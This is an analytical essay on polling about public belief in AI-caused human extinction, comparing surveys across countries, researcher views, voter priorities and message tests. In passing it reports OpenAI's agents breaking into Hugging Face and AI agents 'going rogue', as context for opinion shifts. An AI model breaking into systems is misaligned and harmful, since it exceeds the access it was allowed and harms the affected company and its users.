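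The August post also suggests, more speculatively, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. The figures rose by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by 1.25 points a month after that, the same rate as in the months after the launch. But the difference between 0.45 and 1.25 has a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 1.9, so the apparent acceleration could be due to chance. Both rates depend on the December 2025 figure. If that survey happened to undercount people who name AI, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast.

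### The people who take surveys on Prolific

Prolific is an opt-in panel, so the true uncertainty is larger than these margins. In a comment on *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), which describes the Observatory's first survey, Peter Wildeford warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific data without reweighting it. He noted that the panel's members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Biden won about 51% of the national vote. The Observatory's posts don't mention any weighting.

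The political tilt may lower the Observatory's figures. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, about 3% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 6% of Republicans, partly because so many Democrats chose climate change. But familiarity with AI could raise the Observatory's figures. At least 80% of each group in the April 2023 survey had heard of ChatGPT, less than five months after its launch, and people who spend a lot of time online probably hear about AI incidents sooner than others.

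A constant bias would distort both figures but not the rise between them. Suppose Prolific members were always 5 points more likely than other Americans to name AI. The true figures for December and August would then be 19% and 29%, still a 10-point rise. But if the gap had widened from 3 points to 8 over the summer, because the panel followed the news more closely, half of the measured rise would come from the growing bias. The margin of error doesn't account for either kind of bias.

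A YouGov poll gives some reason to think the Observatory's figure is too high. In August 2025, 16% of Americans in YouGov's poll picked robots or AI when they could choose up to three causes of extinction from a list. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. A list should make people more likely to choose AI, unless people given one use fewer of their choices. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the Observatory asked only what "could potentially" cause extinction.

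Rethink Priorities also recruits through Prolific, but it adjusts the results. For its 2023 American poll, it estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, education, income and party. It then used these estimates to predict how each type of person in the population would answer, and averaged the predictions according to how common each type was. Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct the results if Prolific participants are unusually interested in AI.

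### Lower figures from Rethink Priorities

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports an almost identical open question, asked for Rethink Priorities. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, 1,452 adults in Great Britain listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The researchers weighted the answers by age, education, region, recent vote and other traits. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked the results by hand. As in the Observatory's surveys, robots counted as AI and unspecified technology did not.

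An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI when asked what could end humanity. Far more would name climate change (58%), nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) or cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%).

The Observatory's own figure for Britain that year was 19%, according to a list of polls kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The two polls used nearly the same question, but their results differ by 10 points, as much as the latest rise in the Observatory's polling. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap if the Observatory questioned about 300 people, as it did in the United States. Differences in weighting, quality checks or wording may have produced it.

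Elsey and Moss also compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British respondents chose up to three threats from a list. In the open question, 58% named climate change, compared with 38% who chose it in the YouGov poll. This makes sense because nearly everyone answering the open question filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two threats each. But only 9% named AI in the open question, compared with 17% who chose it from YouGov's list. Either AI doesn't occur to many people until they see it listed, or they think of it but fear looking silly, and the poll can't show which.

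The share was smaller in a US poll by Rethink Priorities in April 2023, which allowed only one answer. Only 4% chose AI, which came last of five causes, behind pandemics (8%) and nuclear war (42%). The Observatory's 12% from the same month is compatible with this, because it includes people who put AI second or third. When a reader compared the ranking with forecasters' much higher estimates for AI, one of the researchers pointed out that AI could be many people's second choice and the poll would not show it.

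### AI researchers and their biggest worry

The lowest figure comes from a survey of AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In June and July 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% began the questionnaire, and the final data included 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

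The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it. They present the 3% figure as a correction to public debate about extinction.

This 3% can't be compared directly with the Observatory's 34%, because the Observatory asks what could cause human extinction, while the London team asked for the biggest worry about AI. A researcher who thinks AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, but puts the chance at one in a thousand, might well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. She would count as aware in the Observatory's survey but would not be among the 3% in London. The public could also give three answers and the researchers only one, so the two groups could hold the same opinions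 and still produce very different percentages.

The 3% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4% before rounding). One answer could fall into up to three categories, so the share of researchers in at least one of these four is between 4.0% and 10.4%. Karanam, the project's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Some of that group may have had lesser dangers in mind. For example, one answer under alignment was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, which need not lead to extinction.

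Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities give a different impression. PauseAI's list includes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 14% to 19.4% on average, depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treats researchers as if they could foresee the future. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the forecasts, but a question about worry still doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

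### What a person who names AI believes

People who name AI connect it with extinction without the pollster suggesting it, but they don't necessarily expect extinction. The Observatory asks everyone for three events, including people who think humanity is almost certain to survive the century, and it counts an answer of AI the same way whether the person sees a 50% chance of extinction from AI or a one-in-a-million chance.

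Readers of the December 2025 post raised this objection and added that people may know the argument about AI but leave AI out because they consider three other threats more likely. The author accepted both points but doubted that they mattered much, arguing that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. The British results make this reply hard to accept. Of Elsey and Moss's 1,452 respondents, 1,302 named three threats, and climate change, war and pandemics would fill all three spaces for many of them. Some people who had heard the argument and half believed it must have gone uncounted.

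The Existential Risk Observatory prefers to count the people who name AI rather than ask for a probability because, it says, many participants will give a number, sometimes a high one, even when nothing else they write suggests that they see a danger. In the first survey, in December 2022, it also asked 500 Americans and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. Their average answer was 13.5%, although only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had named AI just before.

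Some people who write "AI" may also be thinking of humans misusing it, and some who write "nuclear war" may be imagining one started by an AI system.

YouGov's closed question had shown no lasting growth in concern by mid-2025, yet the share who named AI unprompted doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. Both trends could be real if many people who once would have called AI a threat only when asked about it now think of it themselves. *Pulse 2024*, a Rethink Priorities survey, offers some support for this, since it found that Americans' everyday worry about AI had grown modestly. A randomly chosen respondent from summer 2024 would be more worried than one from April 2023 in about 58% of such pairings, where 50% would mean no change. But that question covered all the harmful effects of AI, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with the increase.

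## Public opinion outside the United States

Politico's September 2026 poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Public First surveyed 12,407 adults, more than 2,000 in each country, on the same three days. It asked everyone the same questions, although translation can change the meaning of a phrase such as "moderate risk".

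### Six countries on extinction and a pause

More than half of adults in every country surveyed saw at least a moderate risk, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's article. The share was nearly two-thirds in Britain, Canada and France, about the same as in the United States. A Ukrainian summary, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, gives a range of 55% to 65%, so the 55% must come from Germany or Spain. Between 22% and 33% of people, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none.

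Americans differed most from the others in how often they chose the strongest answer. In the United States, 17% chose it, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries and about 11% across the other five, if each country counted equally. In the Ukrainian summary, this answer is that humanity will almost certainly be destroyed, which matches the wording in The Blaze.

| Country | See at least a moderate risk | Want a pause |
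|---|---|---|
| Britain | nearly two-thirds | 50.8% |
| Canada | nearly two-thirds | 50.2% |
| France | nearly two-thirds | 48.3% |
| United States | 63% | 47.7% |
| Germany | at least 55% | 45.1% |
| Spain | at least 55% | between 45.1% and 50.8% |

The exact figures for a pause come from 72news.ru, a Russian news site, which wrongly describes them as the shares of people who see a risk. The site gives no pause figure for Spain, but reports that 39.8% of Spaniards wanted AI development to continue. This was the highest share in favour of continuing, though it does not necessarily mean that support for a pause was unusually low, because Spain also had fewer undecided people. The published ranges imply that 9% to 15% of Spaniards gave neither answer, compared with 22% of Americans.

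The margin of error for the difference between two countries is about 4 points, allowing for weighting. Of the five countries with exact figures, only Britain and Canada differ from Germany by more than that. The rest of the ranking could be due to chance.

Politico also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind in AI if it meant developing the technology more safely. Majorities in Canada and Britain (53%) said yes, while nearly half of Trump voters in the United States said their country should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. This question is a tougher test than the one about a pause because it names a downside. That downside is smaller for the European Union, which has no lead to lose. It has almost no developers of the most advanced models, and its main contender is the French company Mistral.

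Caution about AI was largely shared across party lines in Europe and Canada. In all six countries, people were also more likely to think AI workers who warn of human extinction are sincere than to dismiss the warnings as marketing.

### Hope and unease in larger surveys

Surveys about AI in general have more positive results. Gallup and Microsoft interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries and found that optimism outweighed concern overall (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, while 41% felt worried, sad or angry (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% had both kinds of feeling. Gallup also counted curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about something they fear.

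Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were Egypt, the Palestinian territories and the United States, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a Mexican news report. Positive feelings therefore prevailed in Britain and Canada, even though nearly two-thirds of adults in both countries told Politico they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

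Timing may explain part of the contrast. Gallup surveyed people in 37 countries and published the results on 22 September, only two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, so most of the answers probably predate his warning. The two results are also compatible, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what a much more capable system might do. A survey of feelings about AI is therefore a poor guide to beliefs about extinction.

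China was the most optimistic country in Gallup's survey. Among Chinese adults who had heard of AI, 93% expected it to help people in their country, and the same share expected it to improve their own daily lives. Vietnam came next, with 91% on both questions. In Singapore, 77% expected AI to help the country and 83% expected it to improve their lives. Only 36% of Americans thought AI would mostly help. Crónica reports this 36% as negative answers, but Cave reports it as positive ones, which fits better with the United States ranking as the most concerned country in the survey.

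Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI about its future effects. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 25 countries most of these people expected AI to improve their daily lives, and in 18 most expected it to benefit their country. In Malawi, only 12% of adults had heard of AI, so the results there leave out the views of most adults.

These polls don't show how many people in China think AI could end humanity. Politico did not poll there, and Gallup's survey covered five other subjects: emotional response, knowledge, use, expected impact and trust. The same is true of Vietnam, Singapore and most other countries Gallup surveyed. Gallup plans to publish results for 140 countries in January 2027, but they will cover the same five subjects, so they won't show how countries compare on extinction or loss of control.

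Other international surveys also focus on the nearer effects of AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) describes an earlier survey that asked people in 25 countries about their concern and excitement over AI, and about whom they trusted to regulate it. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness worldwide, often in the same people.

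In Ipsos surveys, the share of people who said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The questions were about products and services that use AI, so the rise may reflect people's experience of chatbots and translation apps more than their view of superintelligence.

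Public First also asked people in 15 countries about their main worries for the next five years. Just over a third ranked AI development among them, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). This result came out in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who chose AI could have been thinking of jobs, misinformation or any of its other effects.

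Two comparisons of Western countries found more negative views of AI in the English-speaking ones. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reported another nine-country survey, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was good or bad.

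| Survey | Countries | Kind of concern | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | 6 | extinction | risk that AI destroys humanity; a pause |
| Gallup, September 2026 | 37 | general unease | feelings, use, trust and expected effects |
| Pew, September 2026 | 37 | general unease | concern and excitement, jobs, inequality |
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | general unease | concern and excitement, trust in regulators |
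| Ipsos, 2025 | 30 | general unease | products and services that use AI |
| Public First, June 2026 | 15 | general unease | main worries for the next five years |
| YouGov | 9 | general unease | effects on jobs, healthcare, news and daily tasks |
| Survey reported by Social Europe | 9 | general unease | whether AI harms society |

Academic research provides little evidence about how people outside the United States view existential risk from AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, was almost absent from the empirical research. The studies were also concentrated in rich countries. Of the 251 studies, 28.3% covered the United States and 8.4% covered China.

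### Why countries differ

In Gallup's survey, people in wealthy Western countries used AI a lot but feared its effects, and they tended to think it would be better for them personally than for their country. Gallup's researchers call this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). The seven wealthy Western countries in the survey dominated Gallup's ranking of the most concerned.

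Wealth alone can't explain the differences in optimism between countries. Singapore and Israel are rich and optimistic, while Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Malawi and Egypt are much poorer and were among the least optimistic countries surveyed. Gallup's Western group is also an unusual selection. It consists of the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. English is the main language in five of these countries and an official language in Malta. Once Gallup adds Germany, France and Spain, the worry may turn out to be mostly in English-speaking countries rather than across the West.

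News coverage is one possible reason. American researchers and executives issue most of the prominent warnings, and people who read English can follow them directly. But the surveys did not record what news respondents had seen, and Singapore, where English is widely spoken, is among the most optimistic countries. Edward Lim, who works for a start-up programme linked to the National University of Singapore, told Cave that concern in the country seemed to be growing as news of AI agents going rogue spread, though this is only one person's impression.

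The divide between English-speaking and other countries is also weaker on the question of extinction. In Politico's poll, the French were about as likely as the British, Canadians and Americans to see at least a moderate risk. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, France was the only country surveyed where more people expected AI to harm Europe's economy (36%) than to help it (22%). Spaniards were the most optimistic, with 39% expecting a benefit and 21% expecting harm. Both countries' views of the economy match their answers in Politico's poll fairly well, and language explains little of either country's position.

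Trust in government to regulate AI varies even more between countries. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% of people in India and 74% in Indonesia trusted their own country to do this, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. People who were enthusiastic about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. This may be because people have less reason to worry if they believe the government will prevent the worst outcomes, or because people who already like AI are more inclined to approve of how their country handles it.

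Governments can also shape opinion through the way they present AI. Husan Chahal of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, says many Asian governments describe AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She adds that these governments may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give them less prominence in policy. This may help explain optimism in China and Vietnam. But Americans are among the most worried, even though the Trump administration has heavily promoted the AI industry and asked people not to spread pessimism, so official enthusiasm probably persuades people only when they trust the officials.

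Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, attributes the fear in Politico's poll to inexperience with AI, and expects people to worry less as they become familiar with it. At least a third of respondents in every country except Spain had rarely or never used AI. Spain also had the highest share in favour of continued development, which fits his argument. However, it does not fit his argument that support for a pause was lowest in Germany, where respondents had less experience with AI than those in Spain.

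Gallup's results give Chilson some support within countries but little between them. In almost every country, the heaviest users were the least anxious. In the United States, worry was highest among less frequent users (80%), followed by people who had never used AI (74%) and daily users (68%). Daily users may be less worried because people who dislike AI avoid using it every day. Americans were more likely than Vietnamese to use AI daily (23% compared with 12%), yet the Vietnamese were far more optimistic.

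The very high figures from China and Vietnam may also reflect a reluctance to criticise. Both are one-party states whose governments promote AI, and a cautious respondent might give an interviewer the approved answer. A question about daily life is less dangerous than one about political leaders, but a respondent who sees AI as a national project might treat the two alike. Results from other countries suggest that this reluctance cannot be the whole explanation. More than two-thirds of people in Nigeria and Israel, which both hold competitive elections, also expected AI to improve daily life. In Egypt, where criticising the government can be dangerous, negative feelings about AI prevailed. Reluctance to criticise could still have raised the Chinese figure of 93%, and Gallup could estimate by how much if it let a random half of respondents answer without the interviewer seeing their choices.

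## How worry about extinction ranks against other issues, and which warnings move people

Most American voters who think AI is likely to end humanity do not rank AI among their top issues. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, which finished in early June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

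The headline goes too far in describing that quarter as people who "don't care", because someone who named prices and healthcare had used both choices and might still have put AI third. The result is still odd, since most people who thought humanity would probably die out would surely name the cause as one of their two choices, unless they believed extinction was a long way off.

### Believers and everyone else

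The published figures also allow a rough check on whether people who expect extinction give AI more priority than other people do. If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without prioritising AI, the remaining 2% did both:

believers who prioritise AI = 2 / 27 = 7.4%

everyone else who prioritises AI = (6 − 2) / (100 − 27) = 4 / 73 = 5.5%

If these figures are exact, believers were barely more likely than other voters to prioritise AI. But The Argument rounded them to whole numbers, so the 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%. The share who did both is the difference between the two, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

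| Share of voters who did both | Believers who prioritise AI | Everyone else who prioritises AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest possible) | 3.8% | 6.1% to 7.5% |
| 2% (as published) | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 3% (highest possible) | 10.9% | 3.4% to 4.8% |

Voters who thought extinction likely may therefore have been half as likely as other voters to prioritise AI, or three times as likely. Jain writes that "exactly one-quarter" of voters were in the overlooked group, but even if the 25% is exact, the figures don't show which group was more likely to prioritise AI. It is much more certain that few of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, since at least 89% of them left it out of their top two issues, however the figures were rounded.

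The same figures suggest that about two-thirds of the voters who did prioritise AI did not think extinction likely. Rounding also makes this share uncertain, but many of these voters must have cared about AI for another reason, such as jobs.

### AI in the November midterms

Before the midterm elections on 3 November, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) but almost level with abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%).

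Pew let voters call as many of its 16 issues "very important" as they liked, so the 44% for AI does not mean that AI had become seven times as important since The Argument's poll. The percentages for the 16 issues average 51%, which puts AI a little below average.

An Associated Press and NORC poll in October had a similar result. According to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. About 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living, and 7 in 10 of ending the war with Iran.

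AI falls behind other issues when voters have to pick just one. In the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), the economy came first and the state of democracy second. A separate Associated Press election poll found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important problem and three in ten named democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor*, a Romanian news report. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

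| Poll | What voters did | Result for AI | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, June | named their top two issues | 6% | not reported |
| Pew, October | said how important each of 16 issues was to their vote | 44% | economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | rated possible priorities for Congress | about 40% (new AI laws) | cost of living, about 80% |
| CBS exit poll, November | said whether each subject was a major factor | over half (AI data centres) | cost of living and corruption, about 90% |

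As the last row shows, AI became a campaign issue through data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which it runs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. Several winning candidates, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, made them central to their campaigns. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, while 8% liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, dislike was three times as common as approval.

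People usually vote against data centres for reasons other than extinction. Earlier CBS polling linked the opposition to fears for the local environment and resources. But people who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more opposed to having a data centre in their community, so some voters may have been objecting to AI in general.

### A test of eighteen messages

If many people worry about AI without making it a priority, campaigners need to know which warnings would persuade them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared eighteen messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. All four authors work in advocacy or communications. They accept the argument for existential risk and say it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. However, they had already concluded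 from psychology research that such messages would do badly, and they ran the survey to support that conclusion.

There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw fifteen random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The aim was to learn what would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops respondents from rating every message highly. A simple way to score it is:

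score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If respondents chose a message as the best 1,000 times and as the worst 500 times, it would score (1,000 − 500) / 3,500, or about 0.14.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six, so the paper's abstract exaggerates when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics".

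People aged 65 or over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, while messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. Messages about weapons of mass destruction worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The scores show only how the messages compared with each other. Every set had one winner and one loser, so the scores had to average zero across all the messages, and some theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. A warning about extinction could be less compelling than one about children and still persuade a useful number of people.

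Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Without one unusual message about an AI therapist, mental health would have scored about zero instead of clearly below it. Existential risk might have scored better with different wording. Its poor results in most age groups don't rule this out, because every group saw the same three messages.

A more serious problem is that the survey didn't require anyone to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme could therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than campaigners would expect from its score. A campaign could test this by sending different messages to random halves of its mailing list and counting the letters each half sends.

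Concern about jobs was growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that half of American adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, about the same share as were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%).

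Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about everyday harms to make AI more important to voters, who would then demand laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. Some campaigns have chosen their messages on this basis. The weak point is the assumption that voters would demand such laws. A voter who fears for her job might be satisfied with a jobs guarantee or a basic income, which The Argument found voters would support if AI caused widespread problems. Neither policy would stop a company from building superintelligence. Independent safety testing or slower development could help with both problems, but campaigners would still have to persuade people who joined because of jobs to ask for those measures.

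### An hour at Harvard

The message test presented each warning in only a sentence or so, while a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 spent about an hour on the argument. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

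Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and end of a public event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

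The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the effect. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89, so a few changed answers can push it into the next range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
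|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew least about the argument changed their views most, as one would expect if the talk told them something new. Another explanation is that newcomers were more eager to agree with the speaker. The survey was anonymous, which would reduce any pressure to agree, but Kestin and Soares accept that anonymity could not remove it. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people.

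The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and their median estimate was already 50% before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%, though that question did not tell them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the argument. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some left because they were unconvinced, the results would overstate the effect. Nobody followed up weeks later to see whether the changes had lasted, and no comparison group answered both surveys without hearing the talk.

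The study also provides little evidence about priorities, because respondents could easily call AI risk a priority without ranking it against other issues. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. But 70% of American voters had agreed with the same sentence in a YouGov poll in July 2023, and AI still came low on their lists of issues three years later.

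### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

AI ethics campaigners, who work mainly on harms that AI does now, fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems such as bias, surveillance and lost work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in PNAS in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then measured their concerns.

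The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. The experiments are good evidence that one worry does not displace another in a reader's mind. They can't show whether newspapers and legislators neglect present harms when extinction is in the news, since limited space and time let them take up fewer issues than a person can worry about.

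### Why the worry stays low on the list

Extinction from AI probably ranks low mainly because it seems distant, and other distant problems rank low too. The Center Square's Voters' Voice Poll asked 2,527 registered voters in October to pick their top three issues from a list of 21. Of these voters, 46% chose inflation and 13% chose government spending and the national debt. The government now spends more on interest than on defence, but people notice the price of petrol every week. Karlyn Bowman of the American Enterprise Institute, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, said that people don't think about the debt in their daily lives.

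Extinction from AI is even more remote from people's experience, since it has never happened and most know it only from films. Voters in The Argument's poll also opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI was already most common. Support for strong measures seems to grow once people can see AI in use.

People may also think the danger is further away than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that almost everyone underestimates exponential growth. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks now and two-hour tasks in four months. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks two years from now, but continued doubling would lead to 64-hour tasks. The lower prediction is a mistake only if the doubling continues.

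A second explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a body of psychological research, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a slogan such as "everyone dies" attracts attention and then triggers this defence.

Their own evidence raises doubts about this. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they scored better than messages about existential risk. The authors also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did mobilise the public. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may well be right, but it implies that familiarity matters more than fear of death. The Harvard results don't settle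 the question, because people who avoid thoughts of death were unlikely to attend.

People might also feel that they can do nothing. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling major global problems, says many people fear a catastrophe from AI but "feel powerless to make a difference". Respondents in a survey by Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, similarly described technological change as something that happens to them. A voter who believes no candidate can prevent extinction has little reason to choose between candidates on that basis.

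80,000 Hours replies that politicians listen more than people think. It cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff have some reason to say this even if it isn't true, because answering constituents is part of their job. It is also unclear how much helplessness contributes to the low priority people give AI. A pollster could ask people who think extinction is likely whether anything they did would matter, then compare how those who say yes and those who say no rank AI.

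Finally, the parties have had no clear conflict over AI to guide voters. Parties can strongly affect which issues their supporters care about. Between the 2022 and 2026 midterms, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democratic voters who called the economy very important rose from 65% to 88%, while the share of Republican voters fell from 92% to 82%. AI may be starting to divide the parties in the same way. In Pew's October figures, 54% of people who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans.

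But a partisan fight over AI would not necessarily raise its national ranking. Climate and environmental policy is among the most divisive issues in Pew's survey, with 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters calling it very important. Overall, 41% called it very important, three points below AI. If AI became a Democratic cause, campaigners might gain support among Democrats and lose it among Republicans.

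### Could an incident change priorities?

Campaigners reply that today's ranking may not last. 80,000 Hours argues that public opinion on AI is very flexible, and that future incidents will probably cause sudden jumps in how much people worry about AI and how important they consider it. It thinks the government would not stop the race to superintelligence unless AI risk became one of the country's top three priorities. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter to the public. Jain compared AI to abortion, because polls taken before the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022 did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans.

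The public's priorities have changed rapidly before. Abortion became much more important to voters within months of a Supreme Court ruling on it. The month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

AI was still 11th of 16 in the ranking Pew published on 8 October, after the Hugging Face break-in in July and Jacob Coxon's warning in September. There is no earlier answer to the same question, so we can't tell how far AI had climbed, but it had not jumped to the top as terrorism did in 2001. The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was bad for society also barely rose between August and September, which does not fit the claim by 80,000 Hours that opinion was "already shifting rapidly".

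Petrol prices had a much larger effect on public concern over the same year. In January, before the war with Iran, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy. That share rose to 60% by July and 74% by early October. Drivers pay more when petrol prices rise, but few voters lost anything when AI agents broke into a company most had probably never heard of. A fairer test of the campaigners' prediction would be an AI incident that killed people or cut off essential services.

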